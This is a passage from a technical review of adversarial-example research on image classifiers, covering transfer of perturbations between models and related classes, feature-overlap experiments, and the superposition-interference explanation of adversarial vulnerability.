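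where *x′* is the perturbed picture and *y* its true label. The first term moves *f* towards the target class, while the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct label. Nakkiran then tried the perturbations on a newly trained network that had played no part in the search, and repeated the relabelling test with the fixed rule. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10.

| Perturbation | Fools the attacked network | Same label on a new network | Accuracy after relabelled training |
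|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, limit 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, limit 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary, limit on total size | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on total size | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the surrogate network almost every time but rarely transferred to other networks, and a model trained on them learned almost nothing useful about real images. A successful attack on the surrogate therefore does not prove that the perturbation contains features of the target class.

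Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial perturbations exploit useful features. They also saw support for their account of transfer, because the perturbations a new model learned nothing from were the ones that did not transfer. That is a fair reading, but the second term of the objective, which keeps ten networks on the label "cat", may strengthen the cat features in a picture as well as avoid deer features. A new model trained to call that picture "deer" would then have more trouble learning what real deer look like, even if the perturbation contained some deer features.

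Nakkiran's results for ordinary perturbations were also less favourable to Ilyas and colleagues than their own. With a limit of 8/255, the new model gave the correct label for 23.7% of ordinary test pictures and the label assigned by the fixed rule for 40.4%, so it had learned more from the visible animals than from the perturbations. With the other limit, it gave the correct label slightly more often than the fixed rule's label, for 33.2% of pictures against 27.3%.

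Nakkiran gave another example in which useful non-robust features seem to play no role. The pictures were all black or all white with slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. Such pictures are easy to classify perfectly, and a simple classifier can withstand changes as large as 90% of the difference between mid-grey and black or white. A ResNet-18 overfitted by memorising 10,000 of them, including the wrong labels, and as a result changes of only about 1% of that difference altered its prediction for almost all test pictures.

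#### From the same class to a related class

In these experiments, the old and new models had the same classes. For transfer between related classes, features that help to recognise lizards must also help to recognise snakes in photographs the surrogate never saw. A variant of the relabelling test could check this by perturbing photographs towards "lizard", labelling them "snake", training a new model on them and testing it on real snakes. If a model trained in the same way on perturbations towards "boat" were much worse at recognising snakes, the difference would be evidence for features shared specifically by lizards and snakes.

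Even a positive result would not show whether the shared features were shapes, textures or something else, because a non-robust feature is defined only by its usefulness and fragility. Nakkiran suggests that a perturbation from "dog" to "plane" may make a picture bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky. Engstrom and colleagues give a similar example of a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs. A uniform blue or green tint is a low-frequency change, but it is not part of an animal's body plan. In the same discussion, Hendrycks and Gilmer describe models that learned to classify from high frequencies alone, so useful features can also be high-frequency.

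### How much two models' features overlap

A transferred label doesn't show how many features the surrogate and victim share. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, studied this with ResNet-50 surrogates given different amounts of adversarial training. An ordinary surrogate has a training strength of 0, and a strength of 0.1 means training against very small perturbations. The researchers computed targeted perturbations of at most 16/255 for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using 300 steps and the logit loss. The table gives the targeted success rates on four ordinary victims.

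| Victim | Strength 0 | Strength 0.1 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A little adversarial training of the surrogate raised the attack's success rate on every victim, including ViT and CLIP, whose designs differ greatly from the surrogate's. More training eventually reduced it. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust surrogate does not use many of the fragile features that ordinary victims use, so an attack on it leaves those features unchanged.

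For each of 990 photographs, Springer and colleagues then computed perturbations that each made the surrogate's penultimate layer respond as it did to one of ten other photographs. If the models use the same features, the victim's penultimate layer should also respond similarly to the perturbed photograph and the other photograph. They measured this with the cosine similarity between the victim's two sets of responses, averaged over 9,900 pairs.

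With an ordinary surrogate, the average was 0.33 on VGG-16 and 0.07 on ViT. It rose to 0.53 and 0.20 at a strength of 0.1, then fell to 0.33 and 0.09 at a strength of 5. These changes are easier to interpret than the averages themselves, because the table gives no value for unperturbed pairs. CLIP's average was 0.53 with an ordinary surrogate, even though targeted attacks from that surrogate almost never succeeded on it. CLIP may therefore give moderately similar responses to any two photographs.

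Springer and colleagues concluded that ordinary networks may share few features, or only a few that are especially easy to change. Slightly robust networks seem to share many features with every victim tested. The researchers inferred this from attacks, so a better attack on an ordinary surrogate might reveal more overlap.

The surrogates in the 2021 experiment had no adversarial training. If Springer and colleagues are right, perturbations towards "lizard" may have produced "snake" through a few shared features, even if the models represented the whole body or skin differently. The comparison is loose because the 2021 models learned 15 broad classes, and because FDA, the more successful attack, changed several layers instead of only the last one before the output. Repeating the 2021 tests with slightly robust surrogates would show whether features that survive small perturbations also transfer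 better between related classes.

### Recognisable shapes in averaged perturbations

Individual perturbations usually look like noise, but Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* that many contain recognisable parts of objects, such as a cock's crest or a car's tyre. They thought these parts are hidden because each model adds its own noise and has learned only some of an object's features. Averaging the perturbations that many models produce for one photograph should therefore cancel the noise and combine the incomplete parts.

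They took 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes, and made ten copies of each with slight random noise. They computed a perturbation for every copy on each of 270 networks and averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph. The averages showed clear outlines, such as a shark's, that were invisible in the perturbation from a single network.

To measure recognisability, Menn and colleagues showed people only the averaged perturbations, with the contrast increased. Twelve people labelled each set of 50, choosing from the 20 class names. Excluding the best and worst scores in each set, their average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing. A VGG-16 that was not among the 270 networks identified 56.0% of the averaged perturbations but only 5.5% of those computed on a single ResNet-50.

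Averaging perturbations over many models, which keeps what the models have in common, made them more effective as well as easier to see. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the clean photographs correctly. Their accuracy fell to 63.3% with perturbations from the single ResNet-50 and to 13.2% with the averaged ones, although Menn and colleagues had scaled both kinds to the same size, about 5/255.

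A visible shape in a perturbation comes closest to directly supporting the shape account. Success rates and class correspondences show which label a model predicts, but researchers have to infer the cause. If people could see jointed legs in a perturbation towards "spider", they would know that it contained part of a spider's body plan. Researchers would still need a further test, such as removing the legs from the perturbation, to show that the legs caused a victim model to predict "beetle".

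The recognition test used untargeted attacks, and the object people recognised was the one in the original photograph, so the test doesn't provide this evidence for another class. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect, in which the perturbation contains a negative copy of the object that lowers the object's contrast. In one example, subtracting a frog-shaped pattern from a photograph of a tree frog was enough to change a DenseNet-121's label to "African chameleon", a similar-looking animal, with 81.0% confidence. For targeted attacks, they report that a second effect is more common, in which the perturbation adds features that resemble those of a different class. Only this effect matches what the 2021 explanation assumes.

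They also tested which part of the perturbation mattered. Perturbing only the area inside the object's outline reduced accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack, while perturbing only the background left it between 60.6% and 69.0%. The object mattered more even though it covered less of the picture. But the area inside the outline includes the object's surface, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of shape and texture.

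Averaging perturbations across models may itself favour shape over texture. If models place fine stripes at slightly different positions, the stripes cancel in the average while a broad outline remains, so a clear outline doesn't prove that the individual perturbations lacked texture. The perturbations in the 2021 experiment came from only two surrogates, so any recognisable features in them would probably be incomplete and hard to see.

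### Recognisable patterns that transfer poorly

Averaging over models made perturbations both more recognisable and more effective on other networks. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared targeted universal perturbations with ordinary perturbations for individual photographs, and found that recognisability and transfer do not always increase together.

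When magnified, the universal patterns contained things that people could associate with the target class, such as dog and cat heads, birds, mushrooms and the outlines of cars. Park and colleagues cut random 80-by-80-pixel patches from the patterns and tested each one alone. The most successful patches were also the most recognisable, so the visible parts influenced the classifier. The patterns also kept some of their effect when the researchers moved them across the picture, whereas ordinary perturbations fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels.

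Yet the universal perturbations contained less information that a new model could use. Park and colleagues repeated the relabelling test with random target classes on a ten-class set of ImageNet photographs. A model trained with ordinary perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy on unperturbed photographs, while one trained with universal perturbations reached 23.2%; guessing would give 10%. For every target class, the universal perturbations also transferred less often to another ResNet-18 and to a VGG16.

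When each perturbation had to work on just two photographs instead of one, the new model's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 57.1%. It was 34.3% with 16 photographs and 19.1% with 256. A perturbation that has to work on every photograph apparently can't use many of the features available to one made for a single photograph.

Park and Menn may have obtained such different results because their averaging procedures remove different things. Menn and colleagues combined many models for one photograph, which keeps what the models share. Park and colleagues used one model and many photographs, which keeps what works across photographs but may still be peculiar to that model. A recognisable spider in a perturbation would therefore be evidence that it contains spider features, but those features might not be the ones that transfer. Universal perturbations can transfer well in other conditions, as Xu and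 colleagues found with a "hen" pattern computed on CLIP with a larger limit.

### Transfer to hand-designed edge features

Neural networks may share features because they learn from similar pictures in similar ways, so classifiers with hand-designed features offer a different comparison. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, computed perturbations on a VGG16 and tried them on classifiers that use a histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG. HOG divides a greyscale picture into small cells and records how strongly the edges in each cell point in each of a few directions. With cells of 8 by 8 pixels and six directions, a picture of 64 by 64 pixels becomes a list of 384 numbers, which is the classifier's only input.

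Hsain and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and perturbed them by at most 4/255. They tried two untargeted attacks, one with a single step and one with ten. Across four kinds of classifier and seven HOG settings, the single-step attack lowered accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. It lowered the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network, by 14.4%. They concluded that hand-designed features give no inherent protection.

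Much of this drop may have occurred because some classifiers had partly memorised their training pictures. Hsain and colleagues tested the classifiers on perturbed versions of those pictures, and any disturbance could remove the advantage of memorisation. The table also gives the classifiers' accuracy on clean pictures held out of training, which Hsain and colleagues measured when choosing settings.

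| Classifier | Held-out clean pictures | Clean training pictures | After one-step attack | After ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% |

The kernel support vector machine lost more than half its accuracy under the one-step attack, but it was almost as accurate on the attacked pictures as on new, clean ones. The nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate on attacked training pictures than on new ones. The linear support vector machine gives the clearest evidence of transfer, because it was about equally accurate on clean training pictures and new ones, yet its accuracy fell from 42.0% to 27.4% under the attack.

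Random noise of the same size might also have caused some of that fall, but the paper reports no comparison with random noise. It also covers only one surrogate and one image dataset, without repeated runs. The size of the perturbations is also uncertain. Hsain and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between clean and perturbed images for a limit of 8/255, but a change within that limit would leave most photographs with a similarity above 0.99.

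The one-step attack did more damage than the ten-step attack in every case. Hsain and colleagues suggest that repeated steps exploit complex features specific to the VGG16, while a single step disturbs simple edges that HOG also records. The difference could also be due to perturbation size. A single step moves nearly every pixel value by the full permitted amount, whereas later steps in the ten-step attack can partly undo earlier ones, so the one-step perturbations may have been larger overall.

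If the linear classifier's drop in accuracy reflects real transfer, perturbations can disrupt edges that matter to a classifier that uses hand-designed features. These edges could belong to an animal's outline or to its fur and scales, since HOG records both. The attacks were untargeted, so the result doesn't show whether the perturbations added edges typical of another class or only damaged those already present. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by running targeted attacks and checking whether perturbations towards "cat" made the HOG classifiers predict "cat", or the related class "dog", more often than "truck".

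## Overlapping internal representations as a rival explanation

A perturbation might move a victim network towards "beetle" without adding anything to the picture that looks like a beetle or a spider. This could happen if the network represents different things by overlapping patterns of internal activity, so that changing one pattern also changes another. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* that such overlaps make networks vulnerable and also explain why attacks transfer. They published a revised version at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, as *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

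They studied surrogate and victim models with the same classes and did not measure spatial frequency. Applying their account to lizards and snakes, or spiders and beetles, is therefore an inference.

### Superposition and interference

Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers often assume that a feature, such as fur or a wheel, corresponds to a direction in this space. The more strongly a picture shows the feature, the further the point lies in that direction.

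A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, just as a plane has room for only two. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. This usually does little harm, because any one picture contains only a few of the features. But strengthening one feature also changes the apparent strength of every feature whose direction overlaps with it, an effect called interference.

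An invented example shows how interference could produce a related label. Suppose a network represents three classes as directions in two dimensions, with "spider" at (0.8, 0.6), "beetle" at (1, 0) and "boat" at (0, −1). It scores each class by multiplying the matching coordinates of the class direction and the picture's internal point, then adding the products. If a perturbation shifts the internal point by (0.8, 0.6), directly towards "spider", the "spider" score rises by 1, the "beetle" score rises by 0.8 and the "boat" score falls by 0.6.

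| Class | Calculation | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| spider | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 | +1.0 |
| beetle | 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 | +0.8 |
| boat | 0 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 | −0.6 |

Suppose a victim model has the same arrangement of features but no "spider" class. It gives a photograph of a boat a score of 1.0 for "boat" and 0 for "beetle". If the perturbation causes the same internal shift in the victim, the scores become 0.4 and 0.8, and the victim predicts "beetle". This example assumes that two models with different classes arrange their features alike, which Stevinson and colleagues did not test.

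### The best perturbation in a linear network

In a simple enough network, the arrangement of directions exactly determines the best perturbation. Stevinson and colleagues analysed a network in which an encoder matrix $W_e$ compresses the input $x$ into a short vector $h = W_e x$. The network then scores each class $c$ as $z_c = w_c^\top h$, where $w_c$ is the direction of that class.

An attacker wants to move an input from class *j* to class *k*, so they need to raise $z_k - z_j$. A perturbation δ shifts the internal point by $W_e\delta$ and therefore changes the difference in scores by

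$$(w_k - w_j)^\top W_e\,\delta = \delta^\top\, W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

The right-hand side is the product of δ with a fixed vector. Among all perturbations of the same length, the one that points in the same direction as that vector gives the largest product. If the total size of the perturbation is at most ε, the best choice is

$$\delta^{*} = \epsilon\, \frac{W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)}{\lVert W_e^\top (w_k - w_j) \rVert_2}$$

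Suppose the input in the invented example has only three numbers, which measure legs, shell and hull, and the encoder sends them in the directions of "spider", "beetle" and "boat". To apply the formula and turn a boat into a spider, the attacker calculates $w_k - w_j$ = (0.8, 0.6) − (0, −1) = (0.8, 1.6). Its products with the three encoder directions are 1.6 for legs, 0.8 for shell and −1.6 for hull. The best perturbation therefore adds legs, removes an equal amount of hull and adds half as much shell, even though the attacker did not aim at "beetle".

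The 2021 experiment limited how much each pixel value could change, rather than the total size of the perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument implies that, under this limit, the best perturbation of a linear network changes every value by the full amount allowed, so the attacker would add as much shell as legs. Weak overlaps can therefore receive as large a change as strong ones.

The formula maximises only the difference between two classes. Stevinson and colleagues note that in a targeted attack, the target must also score higher than every other class. A third class that overlaps with the target can score highest instead, much as "crab" may have competed with "beetle" in the 2021 experiment.

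They also proved that two models share the same best perturbation if one model's arrangement is a rotated or mirrored copy of the other's. For example, turning the invented example by 90° puts "spider" at (−0.6, 0.8), "beetle" at (0, 1) and "boat" at (1, 0). All the overlaps stay the same, and the best perturbation also stays the same if the encoder turns with the class directions. Two models can therefore share a weakness even when their internal numbers differ.

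### Tests on a synthetic task

Stevinson and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task in which they knew every feature. The input had one group of numbers per class, and the correct class was the one whose group had the largest sum. Most of the numbers were zero, and the rest lay between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the groups into fewer dimensions than there were classes.

Unlike with photographs, the correct answer in this task can be recalculated after every perturbation. An attack counted as successful only if the network changed its prediction while the largest group stayed the same.

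They trained five networks for each setting and measured the cosine similarity between the perturbations found by projected gradient descent and those given by the formula.

| Classes | Dimensions | Similarity to the formula | Similarity for random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

The perturbations increased the numbers in the target's group, but they also changed the groups of other classes, which made them look arbitrary at first. The size of these other changes depended on how each class's direction overlapped with the direction of the attack.

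This close match shows that the formula correctly describes the attack, but not that overlap made the attack succeed. In a linear network, the gradient of the usual loss is already a mixture of vectors of the form $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$, so gradient descent will almost inevitably find an attack of this form. An independent replication found the same match in networks with enough dimensions for every class, where the attacks almost always failed.

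#### Transfer between similar arrangements

To test transfer, Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlations between input features. In one condition, the features were independent. In another, each feature of one class appeared with a paired feature of another class. In the third, the classes formed a circle, and neighbouring classes often appeared together. The table gives the average similarity of the arrangements learned by networks with different random starting weights, and the rate at which attacks transferred between those networks. The 2025 figures are for seven classes in two dimensions.

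| Inputs | Similarity of arrangements, 2025 version | Transfer, 2025 version | Transfer, ICML version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.23 | 18% | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 32% | 33% |
| Circular | 0.88 | 94% | 98% |

When the inputs are independent, a network can arrange its classes in many equally good ways, so two networks rarely end up with the same arrangement. When the inputs are circular, the arrangement is almost fixed except for rotation. Attacks then transfer because input changes whose effects add up to an error in one network also add up to an error in the other. These effects often cancel out in the second network if its arrangement is different.

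In a network this simple, however, having similar arrangements is nearly the same as having similar decision boundaries. The result therefore agrees with Waseda and colleagues' finding that errors transfer more often between models with closer boundaries. It also suggests that correlations in the training data could be why the boundaries are close.

#### Removing the overlap

Stevinson and colleagues then gave the network as many dimensions as classes, so that it could place all class directions at right angles. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With no overlap, an attack could change the prediction only by making another group's sum the largest, which also changes the correct answer.

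They also trained a network in which one class direction had to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes left that class's inputs unchanged, as the formula predicts.

The independent replication reproduced the three main toy results: perturbations matched the formula, vulnerability rose with superposition, and attacks transferred more often between networks with similar arrangements. The table compares the shares of inputs that networks still classified correctly under attack.

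| Classes per dimension | Two dimensions: original / replication | Five dimensions: original / replication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% / 100% | 92.0% / 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% / 79.5% | 87.2% / 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% / 50.4% | 59.0% / 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% / 18.7% | 33.5% / 30.1% |

The trend is clear in every column, although the exact values depend on the experimental setup. The replicators trained their networks four times as long, which they think made the ones with two dimensions more robust. They also used a stronger attack.

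The first row doesn't fully agree with the report of no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts, since the original networks with five classes in five dimensions classified only 92.0% of inputs correctly under attack. Some of those inputs may have been misclassified before the attack, or the networks may not have learned exactly perpendicular directions. Removing the pressure to overlap removes most, but perhaps not all, of the vulnerability in this task.

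### Tests on image classifiers

Nobody knows the full list of features in a network trained on photographs, so Stevinson and colleagues set up a network in which they could control the overlap. They inserted a bottleneck just before the output that compressed the network's features to a chosen number of dimensions. The directions for ten classes must overlap heavily in two dimensions but need not in ten.

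For the ICML version, they trained vision transformers with such bottlenecks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They used a ResNet-50 for STL-10, a set of larger pictures in ten classes, because its 5,000 labelled training pictures are too few to train a vision transformer from scratch. They widened the bottleneck from 40 to 200 dimensions on Tiny ImageNet and from two to ten on STL-10.

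They computed two profiles of each attack across the classes, one inside the bottleneck and one for the input, and measured how well they agreed. They left out the original and target classes because any successful attack affects both. If attacks work through overlap, the profiles should agree more in a narrow bottleneck. The table gives the average correlations. The vision-transformer figures are for perturbations of up to 2/255. The MLP-Mixer is neither convolutional nor a transformer.

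| Dimensions per class | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The correlation fell in every column as the bottleneck widened, though less steeply for stronger attacks on the vision transformers. At 8/255, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.30 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.49 to 0.29 on CIFAR-100.

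These correlations describe the structure of attacks on a single network, not their transfer to another. In the 2025 version, Stevinson and colleagues did measure transfer between vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, and found more of it when the bottleneck was narrower. They trained each transformer first, then fixed its weights and added the bottleneck.

#### What the bottleneck leaves unexplained

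Widening the bottleneck barely made the network harder to attack, though it should have helped a lot if overlap there were the main cause of vulnerability. On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer with a two-dimensional bottleneck classified 11.5% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 13.8% for the one with ten dimensions. Accuracy on clean pictures rose much more, from 57.6% to 89.1%.

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to answer a different objection, that a narrow bottleneck makes a network fragile by reducing its capacity. Accuracy on images with ordinary damage, such as blur and noise, rose from 50.2% to 77.2% along with clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability is not just due to a general lack of capacity. But most of the vulnerability remained once the class directions no longer had to overlap. The remaining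 vulnerability may come from superposition in earlier layers, or from something else.

The models in the 2021 experiment had no such bottleneck. A ResNet-50 represents a picture with 2,048 numbers just before its output, and the surrogates had to separate only 15 classes, so their class directions had ample room to avoid overlapping. If superposition contributed to the 2021 results, the overlap was probably among the many smaller features that the network combines to represent a class, such as edges, legs and patches of fur.

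Shared arrangements may also depend on how hard the task is. In the 2025 version, different networks trained on CIFAR-10 arranged the classes in similar ways, with "cat" near "dog". Stevinson and colleagues repeated the test with a vision transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet pictures. It classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and the shared arrangement disappeared. The classes were about equally spaced, in a random order that varied from run to run. They suggest that networks place classes close together when they tend to confuse them. The 2021 victims rarely confused their own classes, so they may not have developed a strong shared arrangement in the last layer.

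Second Look Research's *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability* provides 80 vision transformers trained for a replication of the image tests. Their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to the original study's, at 54.0% with two dimensions and 89.9% with ten. Accuracy alone doesn't test interference, but other researchers can measure the overlaps and attacks without retraining the networks.

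### Why perturbations could look like noise

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a similar account that does not depend on a bottleneck. A network can ignore a little interference, for example by treating weak signals as zero. An attacker can defeat this by slightly strengthening many features that overlap with the target. Suppose 100 features each have an overlap of 0.05 with "spider". Raising each by 0.1 adds 0.005 per feature to the "spider" signal, or 0.5 in total.

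Overlapping representations could explain why a perturbation can look like noise. The features the attacker strengthens may have nothing in common except that their directions overlap with the target's, so their sum need not look like a spider or any other object. Gorton and Lewis offer this as a theoretical explanation and did not test it by examining what perturbations look like.

They studied the link between superposition and robustness in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, controlling superposition by changing how often each feature appeared. Vulnerability increased with superposition, apart from a dip where the network arranged features in opposite pairs. Training these networks on perturbed inputs made them more robust and reduced superposition.

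For real photographs, Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet-18s with different amounts of adversarial training. They could not measure superposition directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's output from a few features chosen from a long list. The autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition.

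They also counted how many of these features were active in each picture. In the last group of layers of a ResNet-18, clean pictures activated 126 features on average, and pictures perturbed by a multi-step attack activated 351. This fits the idea that attacks strengthen many features at once. But a one-step attack raised the average only to 128, and they did not compare either attack with random noise of the same size.

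The results for robust networks have another possible explanation. Adversarial training may discard non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues' account suggests, and a network with fewer features would also be easier to reconstruct. Losing those features would then reduce superposition, even if superposition had not made the original network vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness.

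### Evidence against a simple link

Reducing superposition is not the only way in which adversarial training can make a network robust. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it sometimes increases superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly a layer's activity is distributed over the features:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

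Here $p_i$ is feature *i*'s share of the total activity, and *N* is the number of neurons in the layer. Four features with equal shares give *F* = 4. If one has 97% of the activity and the others have 1% each, *F* is only about 1.2. If ψ is above 1, the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons.

If superposition alone caused vulnerability, more robust networks should have a lower ψ. Bereska and colleagues found that whether ψ rose or fell depended on the task and the size of the network. Networks with spare capacity on simple tasks gained effective features as they became more robust, while small networks and networks trained on complex tasks lost them. The experiments used images of digits and clothing as well as CIFAR-10.

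The ResNet-18 results of Gorton and Lewis may belong to the second group, since ImageNet is a complex task for a small network. Even so, if superposition can rise while vulnerability falls, its total amount can't be what matters most, and the details of its arrangement may matter more. Gorton and Lewis also found that some robust toy networks were more robust than expected from their level of superposition.

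In the 2025 version of their paper, Stevinson and colleagues conclude that overlap between representations (superposition) is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. They examined a network that adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. It represents its inputs as sine and cosine waves in directions at right angles, so the representations do not overlap, but small changes still fooled it. None of the attacks transferred to networks that had learned waves of other frequencies, meaning frequencies in the calculation rather than spatial frequencies in a picture.

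### Shared visible features and interference compared

If adversarial perturbations transfer between related classes because the classes share visible features, a perturbation towards "lizard" should look like a lizard in some frequency band, and filtering out that band should weaken the transfer to "snake".

Interference does not require any such resemblance. The perturbation could combine edges, colours and patches that people associate with neither animal, as long as their internal directions overlap with the target's. The account also doesn't favour low or high frequencies, because an encoder can map a smooth tint and a fine grain to the same direction. The noise-like look of perturbations fits this account but doesn't rule out faint visible features. Menn and colleagues found object outlines by averaging perturbations that had looked like noise when computed on one network.

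The explanations also differ on unrelated classes. Two classes that look nothing alike could still overlap in a crowded network, so a perturbation towards one might produce the other. The 2021 results include no clear case of this, since even the transfer from "fish" to "crab" could come from shared surroundings.

Both explanations could be true of the same network. Pictures of lizards and snakes contain many of the same patterns, so a network trained to recognise one will respond partly to the other. The network's internal directions for the two animals may therefore overlap, and an attacker can then exploit the overlap with changes that look like neither animal. Visual similarity would explain which classes transfer to each other, and interference how a small, apparently meaningless change can be enough to fool the network. The grouping of "cat" and "dog" in the CIFAR-10 networks fits this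 combination.

It is less clear how correlated features come to overlap. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a network separates features that often appear together, so that they interfere less. The replicators found this only when the network had spare capacity. In a narrow bottleneck, paired features moved towards each other and eventually shared a direction. Neither toy experiment reproduces the case of lizards and snakes, which look alike but rarely appear in the same photograph.

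The last layer calculates the "beetle" score from how far the victim's internal representation moves in the "beetle" direction, so any perturbation that raises the score overlaps with that direction, whatever the cause. Observing this overlap therefore does not show whether it comes from shared content or from a lack of room to represent features separately.

Repeating the 2021 experiment on victim networks with different bottleneck widths would help to separate the two explanations. If class representations overlap because the bottleneck is too narrow, widening it should reduce both the overlap and the transfer between classes that look unrelated. If perturbations towards "lizard" still produced "snake" as often in the widest network as in the narrower ones, crowding of the class directions could not be the main reason, though crowding in earlier layers could still contribute.
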